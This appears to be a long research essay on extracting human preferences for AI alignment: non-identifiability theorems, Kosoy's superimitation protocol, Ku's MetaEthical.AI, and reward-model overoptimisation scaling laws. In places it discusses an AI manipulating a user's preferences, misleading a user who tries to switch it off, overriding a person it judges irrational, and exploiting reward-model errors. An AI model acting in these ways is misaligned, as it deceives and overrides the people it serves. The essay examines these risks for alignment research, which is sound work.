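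Researchers could catch this by asking the courier to compare pieces of routes, for instance whether they would rather drive from B to C or not drive at all. Comparing complete routes from the depot to the clinic would never reveal the bonus, however many comparisons the courier made. Skalse and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of pieces, only the scores of impossible events remain unknown. The proof assumes that people make errors exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. A courier who never made errors would reveal less, because the error rate shows how strong a preference is. Pieces of routes are as easy to show in a scanner as whole routes, so a project like this should include them.

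Chance creates a different ambiguity. Suppose the courier loses 2 points on a road when its traffic light is green and 6 when it is red, and each happens half the time. The decision to take the road depends only on the average loss, 4, so a rule with the two numbers swapped predicts the same choices. If the council then keeps the light green, the courier loses 2 points, but the swapped rule predicts a loss of 6. Skalse and colleagues show that a reward function learned from choices of action could assign any value wherever the new environment works differently from the old one, but only if the reward can depend on what an action leads to. Asking the courier to compare a green light with a red one would show which rule is right.

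Observing a rational courier in enough different towns would also clear up most of this. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem is worse because it would remain even if we observed the person in every situation.

### What a scan could settle

Their theorem applies to observers who see only behaviour. A brain scan also shows something about how the brain produces that behaviour, which can differ between two brains with the same policy.

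An appendix to the paper gives an example from poker. Alice holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, believe from his confidence that he has the winning pair, and call so that he can enjoy beating her. Armstrong and Mindermann write each version of Alice as a short program. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Anyone who could read the program would therefore know what Alice wanted.

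Brain recordings might rule out some explanations of the cake eating in the same way. If the brain responded identically to fresh and stale cake, and the person started eating either way, that would fit a habit much better than a comparison of options.

Brain recordings have more trouble separating a person who loves cake from one who hates it but always chooses it. Suppose a group of neurons fires more for cake than for fruit, and the person always takes the option with the higher firing rate. The person may love cake, with the firing signaling how good each option is, or hate cake and pick the worst option every time, with the firing signaling how bad each one is. Neuroscientists take the first reading on the very safe assumption that people mostly go after what they value.

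When a person's motives conflict, working out what they prefer takes a riskier assumption. Suppose the scan shows a strong pull towards the cake along with activity that accompanies the thought "I promised to stop". Perhaps the promise expresses what the person wants and the pull is an error, or perhaps the person loves cake and the guilt is left over from a strict childhood. A better scanner would measure both signals more precisely, but somebody would still have to decide which one the optimiser should follow.

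Reading Alice's program also depends on the labels being right. A variable named "card estimate" has to estimate cards, and neurons don't come with names. In a forum discussion of a related proposal, one commenter gave the example of a thermostat, in which a metal spring opens or closes a switch as the temperature changes. Nobody could tell from the spring whether the device warms or cools the room, because that depends on whether the switch is connected to a heater or an air conditioner.

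### Preferences in a person's own mental models

Stuart Armstrong thinks the problem is impossible to solve in theory but doable in practice, because people already interpret one another using similar assumptions. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he suggests looking for preferences in the mental models people form of real or imagined situations. People label some outcomes in these models as better than others, and Armstrong calls a model together with its label a proto-preference. The cake eater might imagine the taste and label it good, imagine tomorrow's stomach ache and label it bad, and imagine being free of the craving and label that better still.

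The last of these is a preference about a preference, or meta-preference. Armstrong's research agenda would combine all of them into one utility function, using the meta-preferences to decide how much the others count. The craving would then count for little, but he is reluctant to discard any proto-preference completely because he fears where that habit might lead. The Future of Life Institute, which interviewed him about the agenda, describes it as leaving most of the inference to the AI, while people supply the definitions, the assumptions and the method for combining preferences.

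This approach avoids the theorem by looking inside the person. It explicitly makes the normative assumption that the labels in a person's models are roughly that person's preferences. A commenter on Armstrong's proposal questioned whether anyone could find these labels. When you imagine how a friend would feel about a dinner, your brain contains a model of the friend, including the friend's likes and dislikes, and a scanner would have to avoid counting those as yours. The commenter also worried that an AI system relying on a person's models would inherit their errors, so that someone with mistaken ideas about engineering would get a system that was bad at engineering.

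Armstrong answered the second worry by arguing that the models contain categories, which a more capable system can apply using its own knowledge. Someone who thinks "if a person is drowning, I should help them" has a strong preference about clear cases of drowning and a weaker one about borderline cases. The system could help this person with the rescue, or carry it out by a method the person has never heard of. I think this works for drowning, where the category is fairly clear, but it would be harder with "a fair institution", because people disagree even about the central examples.

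The commenter predicted that most neuroscientists would say they couldn't identify such models now or within ten years. Armstrong conceded that his appeals to neuroscience were, for now, mostly at the "science fiction superpowers" end of the spectrum. The experiments on juice, snacks and film appeals do little to change this, because they measured responses to options without isolating the mental model behind them. Even so, the commenter was more optimistic about Armstrong's approach than about any other way of learning values.

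Training a network to predict brain signals, as the 2023 post proposed, probably wouldn't produce such models by itself. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* argues that values appear only at a level of description more abstract than biology but less abstract than population statistics. Training a system only to predict accurately pushes it towards finer detail. For now, wanting to be healthy and wanting to keep one's organs as they are lead to nearly the same choices. Once people could replace their organs with better artificial ones, the two wishes would lead to opposite choices, and a system that had learned the wish to keep one's organs would refuse the operation.

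A commenter on the essay replied that different human brains also encode the world differently, yet visitors to a foreign country can learn its inhabitants' values reasonably well. The commenter suggested having the system find the cases where its plausible interpretations disagree, and asking people about those. This would catch the organ example. The essayist doubted that people give reliable answers about distant possibilities. That is a fair worry, but it supports giving people time to think as much as it supports not asking them.

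### Does the brain contain preferences at all?

Armstrong also holds a more radical view, that "this person has these preferences" isn't a fact about the world. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* compares attributing preferences to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. People adopt much the same stance towards one another because evolution gave them similar capacities for empathy, so the stance feels like plain observation. On this view, a superintelligent AI without those capacities could predict everything humans do and conclude, without being wrong, that they are fully rational.

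A commenter replied by comparing preferences to temperature. A temperature scale can give hotter things higher numbers or lower ones, and you can't choose between the two on simplicity, but that doesn't make heat a matter of interpretation. Likewise, the commenter argued, there is an objective sense in which a person prefers a happy life to one of pure agony, even though any particular scoring function involves arbitrary choices.

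I find this convincing for agony. A person in agony differs from a happy person in ways that don't depend on anyone's scale, and the reversed twin gets those cases wrong in a way that matters. The argument helps much less with the cake, where the person really likes the cake and really regrets eating it. Armstrong's view seems about right for such conflicts. If so, there is no further "true" preference to check the reward model against, and its builders would have to ask whether the person would accept the model's account of them.

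Vanessa Kosoy rejects the claim that humans have no utility function. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she suspects that much of the behavioural research supporting that claim wouldn't replicate. She also points out that people recognise irrational behaviour as irrational, and behave differently once they learn about it. This suggests to her that the irrationality comes from noise or from limits on computation and information, rather than from what people want. She disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann about whether behaviour is enough to infer preferences, and her own method relies on a measure of how well a system pursues a given goal.

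Her observation suggests a practical test, which is to explain temptation to the cake eater and see whether they stop buying cake. If they do, eating it was probably a mistake. But many people understand temptation and keep buying it, and then the test doesn't show whether they have changed their minds or are still giving in. Trusting what people do after learning more is also a normative assumption, though a better one than most.

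I think the claim that there is nothing to get right fails, because anyone who asks whether an AI system is aligned with people already assumes that people have values. The commenter under the 2023 post feared monstrous results, and a result can be monstrous only by some standard. This leaves open whether that standard is a single score, and whether anyone could extract it from a scan.

### Modelling the mistakes

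Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, take a more practical approach by considering only planners with weaknesses people are known to have, such as false beliefs and giving in to temptation. They model temptation by hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how impatient the person is.

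Suppose k is 1 and each step is a day. Before discounting, eating cake tonight is worth 6 points and feeling well tomorrow is worth 10. Tonight, the cake is still worth 6 but feeling well is worth only 10/2 = 5, so the person eats the cake. A week earlier, the cake was worth 6/8 = 0.75 and feeling well was worth 10/9 = 1.11, so the person planned to abstain. Someone who saw both the plan and the lapse could infer that the person values feeling well more, even if the person ate the cake every time.

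Evans and colleagues tested this kind of inference on a small map with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. A simulated person ate doughnuts on two trips. On another trip, the person took a long detour that avoided passing a doughnut shop, and ate at the café. A model that leaves out temptation implies that the person prefers doughnuts and that the detour was noise. The model that includes temptation gave a 59% probability that the person prefers the café. Of 50 human judges who saw the same trips, 54% chose the café. With only 50 judges, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so people in general may be evenly split, and the result is weak evidence that the model's inferences match people's.

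When the judges knew nothing about the person's beliefs, they offered other explanations. Some thought that a person who walked past the nearer doughnut shop hadn't known it was open. The courier could be taking the slow road for the same reason, so the employer should check that the courier knows about the road from B to C before calling the choice a habit or a preference.

This approach never considers an anti-rational cake hater. Leaving that possibility out seems reasonable, but it is a normative assumption, and so is treating the undiscounted values as the real ones. A person who thinks life is too short to refuse cake might say that their real values are the ones they have at the table. Getting this wrong could do harm, because high confidence that someone is making a mistake gives a system a reason to overrule them. Armstrong and Mindermann remark that a robot that best served an irrational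 person's preferences would take control away from that person. Such a robot might lock the cake eater's kitchen, which the cake eater would welcome or resent depending on which explanation was true.

In newer work, researchers mostly accept that assumptions are unavoidable and study which ones are enough. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a condition from van der Laan and colleagues, under which the reward function is exactly identified if researchers know some way of acting whose expected reward is zero in every situation. They might assume, for example, that staying parked is worth exactly nothing wherever the van is. But *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that if people don't decide in the way the method assumes, it can still return a well-defined reward function that isn't theirs.

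Small departures from the assumed model of choice do less harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends its error guarantees to people whose behaviour fits a reward function close to their real one. This includes someone who is slightly confused about the task or who chooses more erratically than the method assumes. If the courier's choices are half as consistent as expected, every inferred score is half its proper size, but the ranking of routes stays the same. The guarantees may not cover a strong, systematic temptation, because the reward function that best fits the behaviour may then be far from the real one.

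People also change as they learn, but earlier models of human error assumed a fixed policy, according to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026). Learning can also be biased. Many people give more weight to good news than to bad, and *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) finds that a biased person in one environment can look exactly like an unbiased person in another where the feedback has a different scale. Researchers can't tell the two apart by observing more, so they would have to intervene, for instance by changing the feedback and watching how the person responds.

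*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's limit and proposes a way to work within it. Researchers collect behaviour on tasks where they already know the reward, and train a model to infer the reward from the behaviour. The same method could be used with brain recordings. The employer could pay the courier a fixed amount for each minute saved in a simulated town, so that any slow route was definitely a mistake, while recording the courier's brain. A network might then learn how brain activity during mistakes differs from activity during good decisions. Applying it to the courier's real choices would assume that a lapse of attention in a driving game looks the same in the brain as a habit of many years. Researchers could partly test this assumption by checking whether the courier gives up the choices that the network marks as mistakes once somebody points them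 out.

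## Could goals be computed from a complete model of a person?

Vanessa Kosoy's superimitation, which the 2023 post cites as support, would need no examples with a known reward. An AI system would compute another agent's goals directly from that agent's policy, then pursue them more successfully than the agent does. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, usually tries only to match the original agent, or to beat it by being less noisy.

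### Which goals does a policy serve?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows any reward function to fit any behaviour, because the planner can be as strange as necessary. Kosoy removes that freedom. She treats every policy as an attempt to get a high score, then looks for a utility function that the policy serves well and that takes few words to state. (A utility function is a scoring rule over everything that might happen.) Her measure is called ADAM, for Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure:

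g(π) = sup over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

The K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. U is a candidate utility function, and M is a programming language that fixes the agent's starting beliefs, in which simpler worlds are more probable. The minimum covers every policy π′ that does at least as well as π on U, given those beliefs. The first term is large when no short program could do as well, and the second is large when the goals or beliefs are contrived. "Sup" is the highest value that any U and M can reach or approach.

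For example, suppose a city has 100 forks, each with a quicker road, and the quicker side follows no pattern. A program that always took the quicker road would need about 100 bits, one for each fork. The courier takes the quicker road at 90 forks. Only about one in 2⁵⁶ random lists of turns does that well, so the shortest program that does as well as the courier needs about 56 bits. Kosoy also has a version of the measure for agents whose beliefs are already known, in which the only penalty is for the length of the utility function. If "arrive quickly" takes 10 bits to describe, that version gives these scores.

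| Candidate utility function | Bits needed to do as well as the courier | Bits to describe it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive quickly | 56 | 10 | 46 |
| Arrive slowly | 1 | 10 | −9 |
| Nothing matters | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Make exactly the courier's turns | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Arrive quickly, except at ten listed forks | 100 | 54 | 46 |

The reversed goal, "arrive slowly", fails because a program that always turned left would do better at it, taking about fifty slow roads when the courier took only ten. The goal of copying the courier's turns explains everything the courier did, but its description is as long as the behavior it explains. Kosoy wants both results, though treating people as aiming for high scores is also a normative assumption.

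The last row is more of a problem because it ties with the first, even though it treats the ten slow turns as things the courier wanted and the first treats them as mistakes. Listing ten forks out of 100 takes about 44 bits, which almost exactly offsets the measure's gain from no longer allowing for mistakes.

A pattern at those ten forks can break the tie. If the quicker road passes a school at each one, "arrive quickly but avoid schools" might take 20 bits to describe, and it explains all 100 turns, so it scores 80. But suppose the ten forks are roundabouts where the courier takes the first exit out of habit. "Arrive quickly but take first exits at roundabouts" might also take 20 bits and score 80. ADAM separates preferences from random slips, but a habit has a pattern, so it can score as well as a preference. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, whose title uses an earlier name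 for her protocol, similarly argues that, across whole societies, human biases may be too numerous and too systematic for even a very capable theory to tell them apart from values.

The measure is also of little use when behaviour is simple, because a policy's score can't be much higher than the policy's own length. "Eat cake whenever there is cake" might take ten bits, so no explanation of the cake eater would score much above zero. Kosoy similarly says that rocks have no canonical utility function. She expects the inference to become stable only for policies that score very highly.

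### Improving on someone whose goals are uncertain

The extreme case is AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable world. Kosoy conjectured that if one AIXI policy were ideal for two utility functions, those functions would be the same locally, except for a positive scaling factor and an added constant. According to a later note on her page, the conjecture is false as stated, but other versions might be true.

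Even a correct version wouldn't be enough for superimitation. The inference can be more or less exact only for an ideal agent, and an imitator couldn't pursue an ideal agent's goals any better than the agent already does. For everyone else, Kosoy warns, errors in the inferred goals might cancel out the benefit of pursuing them better. In the example of the 100 forks, an imitator could save the courier time only at the ten slow forks, where the measure can't show whether the courier made a mistake.

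Kosoy therefore wants to give the imitator some other advantage. It could have more available actions or better sensors than the original, but she finds this disappointing because an AI system should also be better at thinking. She prefers to give it faster computing hardware, which could run calculations the original can't. In the courier's city, the imitator might use this hardware to find a route through roads the courier has never had time to study. An imitator that knew only "arrive quickly" could help a lot there, whether or not the courier's slow turns at the ten forks were mistakes. But if it had treated those turns as mistakes, it would also drive past any schools on the new roads.

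### From agents to an action

Nobody has a person's complete policy, though the discussion so far has taken the courier's as given. It is also unclear where such a policy begins and ends. Kosoy asks whether the outputs are muscle movements or voltages at the edge of the brain, and whether an inner monologue counts. Even if these questions were answered, engineers would have to make the AI refer to the muscles rather than to the sensors attached to them.

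Her protocol gives this work to the AI, which considers many hypotheses about the world and goes through the same steps for each one.

1. *Find the agents.* Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, describe an operation called the bridge transform, which roughly works out which computations a physical universe carries out. ADAM would then pick out the computations that behave like agents.

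2. *Identify the user.* The AI might start up in a room with one person, who can read everything it prints while it watches them through a camera. Each quickly affects the other, which isn't true of the AI and anyone else. If a hypothesis contains no such user, or more than one, the AI discards it. Kosoy adds that the room must contain no other agents.

3. *Infer the user's utility function.* This is the calculation with the forks, applied to the user's whole policy.

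4. *Choose a policy.* The AI picks the policy with the highest expected utility, using each hypothesis's own user to score what happens in that hypothesis.

The last step offers some protection against mistakes. Suppose the AI thinks there is an 80% chance that the courier's penalty for passing the school is 2 points and a 20% chance that it is 10. On the same scale, the ten-minute route past the school has an expected penalty of 10 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 13.6, so the quiet route, at 13, is still better. A reward model that kept only the more probable penalty would send the van past the school. The protection is limited, because the AI would avoid the new five-minute road only if it were more than 75% sure of the higher penalty.

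Kosoy sketches an extended version in which the AI also infers each possible user's beliefs. It would then look for a compromise between the possible users by Nash bargaining, which maximises the product of their gains over a fallback, in this case the policy from step 4.

Beliefs matter because different combinations of beliefs and goals can produce the same choices. A courier who avoids a mountain road may think it carries a 1% chance of losing 1,000 points of utility in a crash, or a 10% chance of losing 100. The expected loss is 10 points either way. Kosoy suggests that one could try to infer just the product of probability and utility, since it may be impossible to separate them. This does no harm if the AI starts from the courier's beliefs. But if the AI assumes a 10% chance of losing 100 points, then replaces the 10% with its own estimate of 1%, the expected loss falls to one point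 and the AI may start using the road.

Her definition of alignment avoids this by requiring the AI to maximise the user's expected utility according to the user's own beliefs. The AI can still know more than the user, because it can start from those beliefs and add new evidence. She conjectures that two agents of the kind her theory describes would reach similar conclusions if they started with similar beliefs and shared most of their evidence, but it isn't clear that people are agents of that kind.

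### Why only the past counts

An AI that served whatever its user wanted in the future could raise its score by changing what the user wants. It might persuade the courier to stop caring about schools, because every route would then be easier to plan. Kosoy's protocol infers goals only from the user as they were before the AI influenced them. The penalty for passing the school therefore stays at 10 points whatever the courier later says, so the AI gains nothing by changing the courier's mind.

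The AI can also apply this to situations the courier has not yet met. In her theory an agent is a program, so identifying the program that was running before the AI arrived also gives its response to later situations. Several programs might fit the same past, and she suggests choosing between them by simplicity.

The rule removes one reason to manipulate people, but others remain. If the courier later tried to switch the AI off, an AI serving the courier's earlier goals might have good reason to mislead the courier. Kosoy doesn't design the protocol to accept correction, and she is pessimistic about approaches that rely on correction because she doubts that anyone can define it precisely enough.

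People also change their minds for good reasons. According to the critique of PreDCA, a user would probably want to leave many decisions to future generations, and the AI would respect this, but the user's goals when the AI starts would still permanently affect the future. How serious this is depends on whether the AI infers how the courier would respond to a good argument, or only the opinions the courier held on the day it started.

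### How far the protocol has got

The protocol specifies what to maximise, but there is no algorithm for doing it. Kosoy's overview describes it as an informal model, the first of several stages. The next stage would be a rigorous toy model with completely unrealistic assumptions, followed by a model that people could conceivably build if all other AI development stopped and they had a hundred years.

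The protocol was first called PreDCA, then Physicalist Superimitation, and then, in notes added to the overview, Computational Superimitation. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, the theory it relies on, is now called Formal Computational Realism.

The clearest progress has been in that theory. In the theory's original form, an AI could give only positive value to running a computation. If a computation amounted to someone suffering, the AI couldn't count it as bad, whatever its user thought. The critique of PreDCA said that solving this would take a breakthrough. In April 2025, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proposed a new bridge transform that removes the restriction. It starts from the possibilities in which as few computations as possible are running, whereas the old transform always left open the possibility that every computation was.

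Kosoy had called this by far the biggest problem with the theory, and therefore with the protocol. Work on the wider agenda has continued since then and includes an April 2026 paper on sequence prediction. She has said the agenda still has more open problems than researchers.

Another objection concerns how the AI finds out which computations are running. The test is roughly whether the physical world would have been different had the computation's result been different. The critique of PreDCA gives the example of one program that searches for a contradiction in a set of axioms and another that tries to show there is none. If one succeeds, the other must fail, so a universe that runs only one of them contains information about the results of both, and the test could count both as running. An AI that looks for people this way might therefore detect a person whose computation isn't being run,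 because other things depend on its result.

The critique's main objection is to the search through hypotheses. Some hypotheses will describe a simulated world whose creators want to influence the AI, and such a world may be simpler to describe than the real one. If the AI believed one of these hypotheses, it could serve the wrong user. Adding a rough model of human psychology might rule out some false users, but the simulators could make them as human as necessary. The search must cover an enormous number of hypotheses to include the true one, and nobody has shown that removing the dangerous ones is easier than finding a safe AI by other means.

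### Starting from the brain

In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019), which describes MetaEthical.AI, June Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including the brains of adult humans. A program then uses the model to work out what those people believe and value. Ku wrote the program in a little-known programming language based on set theory.

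The program starts by looking for a decision algorithm, which describes the brain in terms of beliefs and preferences instead of physical states. Each belief or preference in the algorithm has to correspond to something in the brain that has the right causes and effects. Among these algorithms, the program favours those that compress the person's behaviour well and make the person look reasonably coherent and rational. This last condition, which philosophers call charity, counts against interpreting someone as a cake hater who always picks the worst option. Like Kosoy's assumption that people aim for high scores, this condition has to come from outside the data.

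The program next works out what the beliefs and preferences refer to. Ku starts with sensations, which refer only to themselves, and uses logical and causal relations to extend reference to other things. A preference about "whatever is making that noise" can then refer to children in a playground. Without this stage, an optimiser might satisfy the courier's concern for children by keeping their noise out of the van.

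Finally, the program looks for the values the person would reach by deciding better. People have standards for changing their minds, such as wanting to hear both sides first. Ku first tried to extract these standards from the brain and apply them directly. According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, Ku now thinks the brain is too messy for this. The program instead simulates many ways the person's thinking could continue and combines the results, giving more weight to continuations that satisfy the person's own standards without changing their values for unrelated reasons.

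Suppose that in one continuation the cake eater thinks calmly about the promise to stop and decides to keep it, and in another a head injury removes all interest in food. The first should count for much more. A commenter asked how the program would recognise a distortion, since one person's bias may be another's taste. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's standards for deciding. This rule clearly covers the head injury, but harder cases depend on how well the program has identified those standards.

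A simpler gap was that the code combined people's values as rankings, which show that one outcome is better than another but not by how much. A commenter asked how the code would choose between a middling outcome and an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed that the rankings would have to include gambles as well as outcomes.

Ku knew of only one part of the code that no computer could calculate exactly, the measure of simplicity, and thought an approximation could replace it. The rest might still take an impractical amount of computing. About 42% of the procedures had automated tests at the time, mostly the easier ones, because code written for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on an ordinary one.

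### A small output from a large input

A commenter asked Ku whether the method assumed whole brain emulations of a few people. Ku replied that it more or less did. The original idea was a perfect causal model, but emulations would probably be good enough. The program examines how each brain responds to all possible inputs to find the brain's decision algorithm and work out its rational values. There are too many inputs to try one at a time. A grid of 100 black or white squares has about 10³⁰ possible patterns, and showing a million a second would take about 40 million billion years. With a model of the brain, the program could in principle reason about many inputs at once, just as someone with the vending machine's circuit diagram doesn't need to buy 401 drinks.

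Superimitation has the same feature. Its output is a utility function, which could be short, but its input is the user's whole policy. A program that computed someone's whole policy would do what that person would do in every situation, like an upload. It wouldn't have to copy each neuron, and the AI would never have to let it act. But the method the 2023 post cites still needs something close to a complete model of the person.

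Kosoy's protocol doesn't require people to build davidad's 600,000 microscopes first, because the AI isn't given a scan. It forms its own hypotheses about the user from everything it observes, as it does about physics, and its uncertainty about the user affects which policy it chooses. The AI, rather than the engineers, has to build the detailed model. That might be easy for a very capable system, but people would have to trust its model of the user before they could check its goals. Such a model would be close to the implicit emulation in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*.

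The two methods therefore separate two questions that the 2023 post treats as one. An optimiser may need only a person's preferences, but extracting those preferences may still require much more information about the person.

### Could partial recordings replace the complete model?

For some preferences, a fairly small sample of behaviour is enough. Suppose researchers see the courier at only 40 of the 100 forks, four of them with schools. "Arrive quickly but avoid schools" now scores 40 − 20 = 20, and "arrive quickly" scores about 13, so the right answer still wins, but by 7 points instead of 34. With only ten forks and one school, the same two goals score −10 and about −3, so "nothing matters" wins with zero. The sample has to contain enough choices to offset the points deducted for describing the goal.

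Rare preferences are much harder to recover. Suppose the courier also makes one detour, to avoid waking the nurse who works nights, and that including "don't wake people" would add 10 bits to the explanation. Treating the detour as a mistake adds only about 7 bits, so even with all 100 forks on record, the explanation without the nurse scores better, by 73 to 70. With two such detours, the explanation with the nurse would score better. A complete policy would include the courier's choices in thousands of imaginary towns, where many roads pass under bedroom windows, and including the preference would easily save more bits than it added. This is why the unrealistic part of the input, what the person would do in situations that never arise, matters so much. A powerful AI system would create many of those situations.

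Brain recordings can add evidence about choices the courier does make. They might show that the courier noticed the nurse's window before turning, which would make it less likely that the turn was a mistake. Kosoy's framework can accommodate this evidence because her "policy" covers more than visible behaviour. She speculates that a later version of ADAM would treat parts of a person's inner mental life as inputs and outputs. But a recording made at one fork doesn't show what the courier would do at another.

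The 2023 post would fill that gap with a network trained on the recordings. Researchers could give the network's predicted choices to ADAM, or use the network in place of Ku's causal model. Either way, they would get the goals of the network's version of the courier. If the recordings never included a hospice, the network might predict that the courier would drive past one without giving it any thought. ADAM would then find no preference about hospices, and more predictions from the network would only make that conclusion look more certain. Ku's method would have another problem if the network worked differently inside from a brain, because it would match beliefs to the network's states instead of the brain's.

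A safer way to use partial recordings would be to train many different networks that fit them equally well, infer a utility function from each, and average over these functions as Kosoy's protocol averages over hypotheses. This would preserve uncertainty that is lost when only one network is used. If half the networks predicted that the courier would slow down for a hospice, the AI would have a reason to go around it or ask what to do. If none did, averaging wouldn't help, and a person would have to anticipate the problem with hospices.

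## What happens when a powerful optimiser pursues the extracted model?

A reward model that had missed the courier's concern about hospices could work well for years. Suppose a larger town has 1,000 routes from the depot to the clinic. The model scores 999 of them exactly as the courier would, but overrates the last one, which passes a hospice, by ten minutes. A van that chose routes at random would take the hospice route about once in a thousand trips. An optimiser that scores every route and takes the best would probably choose it every day, because few other routes are good enough to overcome a ten-minute advantage.

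A test on random routes would find this model 99.9% accurate, even though it is wrong about the route the van actually takes. Searching harder for high scores also means searching harder for errors that raise the score. Researchers call it overoptimisation, or Goodhart's law, when hard optimisation of an imperfect measure raises the score but worsens the thing it was meant to measure. This worried the commenter under the 2023 post who preferred exact uploads.

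Some errors only make a plan look better than it is. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals the true value plus an unrelated error, where both follow a bell curve. On average, the real share of any apparent gain is

variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error)

If the two variances are equal, a plan that scores 6 points above average is really about 3 points better than average. More searching still helps, but the real improvement is only half the improvement in score.

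Errors do more harm when they grow as the optimiser moves away from the training data. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. The courier's comparisons would all involve vans driven at ordinary speeds, so a model that learned "faster is better" from them might give its highest score to a van driven past the shops at 90 miles an hour.

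### Choosing the best of n

Gao and colleagues measured how this happens in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on preference labels from this model. Then they had a language model write n answers to each prompt, picked the one that a smaller reward model scored highest, and checked that answer's true reward.

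To measure how much optimisation this involves, they used the KL divergence between the new policy and the starting one. It is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the answers that the new policy gives. If the policy hasn't changed, the KL divergence is zero. For choosing the best of n, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward follows

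true reward = d(α − βd)

Here α is how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β is how quickly the reward model's errors start to cancel the gains. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true reward peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10. Rewards are measured in standard deviations of the true reward, with the starting policy's average set to zero.

| Answers compared (n) | d | True reward |
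|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| About 200 billion | 5 | 2.5 |
| About 7 × 10²⁴ | 7.5 | 1.9 |
| About 7 × 10⁴³ | 10 | 0 |

The reward model's own score would keep rising down the table, so anyone who watched only that score would see nothing wrong. The values of α and β are invented, and the experiments stopped at 60,000 answers. But Gao and colleagues chose the formula using only results up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results at 60,000.

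Nobody could compare 7 × 10⁴³ answers, but reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting policy because each training step builds on the last. With reinforcement learning, the true reward followed a slightly different curve, d(α − β ln d), which also rises and then falls. Distances on the two curves aren't comparable, because reinforcement learning takes much more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement.

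Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true reward held up better under optimisation. More training data also helped, but models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 2024 follow-up, found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model, so leaving out the extraction step wouldn't solve the problem.

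These experiments measured only the gap between a small reward model and a larger one. A model of the courier would also have errors wherever the courier's recorded reactions differ from what the courier wants, for example because the reactions reflect habits or temptations, which are hard to tell apart from preferences.

### How much optimisation can the data support?

The 2022 experiments didn't produce a clear rule for how the curve depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, each plan has an independent true value drawn from a bell curve, so comparing two plans gives no information about a third. M comparisons can involve at most 2M plans. The optimiser has no useful information about the rest, so it can do no better than pick the best of those 2M, which is at most about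 √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above average. A policy with a KL divergence of K from the starting policy can also gain at most √(2K), so the lower of the two limits applies.

The data limit is about 3.9 standard deviations for 1,000 comparisons and about 5.4 for a million. At ten seconds per comparison, the courier would need under three hours for a thousand, but nearly two years for a million at four hours a day.

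Under the theory, K should grow with the logarithm of M. For best-of-n selection, 1,000 comparisons very roughly justify picking from a few thousand plans. An optimiser planning for a whole company would consider far more plans.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, and trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The highest true reward each smaller model could reach grew about as slowly as predicted. The square root of the logarithm fitted well, but the plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, so the experiment supports slow growth more strongly than the exact formula.

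Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study agents that pursue a fixed score over outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an enormous amount of information. By catastrophe they mean a result much worse than the designer could expect from an agent that knew nothing. For example, an untrained robot would just fall over, but a superintelligent robot that maximised a random score over its camera images might make the world uninhabitable.

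In their proof, the designer needs at least

(1 / attainability) × (bits needed to mark out a safe outcome)

Attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring about one particular outcome if it tried. The designer can't name just one good future, because it may be impossible. If each good future has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, the designer needs to identify about a billion of them. Suppose outcomes can be worth up to 1, anything below 0.5 counts as a catastrophe, and optimising a random score produces an outcome worth about 0.01. The second factor is then about 2.3 bits, so the designer must supply at least 2.3 billion bits. A comparison between two options supplies at most one bit. Brain activity in the crowdfunding experiment supplied about 0.018 bits per decision, so the designer would need around 130 billion recordings at that rate.

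I don't think these numbers apply to the courier, because the proof assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Someone who knows that the courier avoids one school can make a good guess about the next. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version with groups of equally good outcomes, and argue that the required information would probably still be enormous. But that version allows no generalising between groups, and a model would have to generalise from schools to hospices. The result is most convincing as an argument that the same mistake in a score is more dangerous when the optimiser is more capable.

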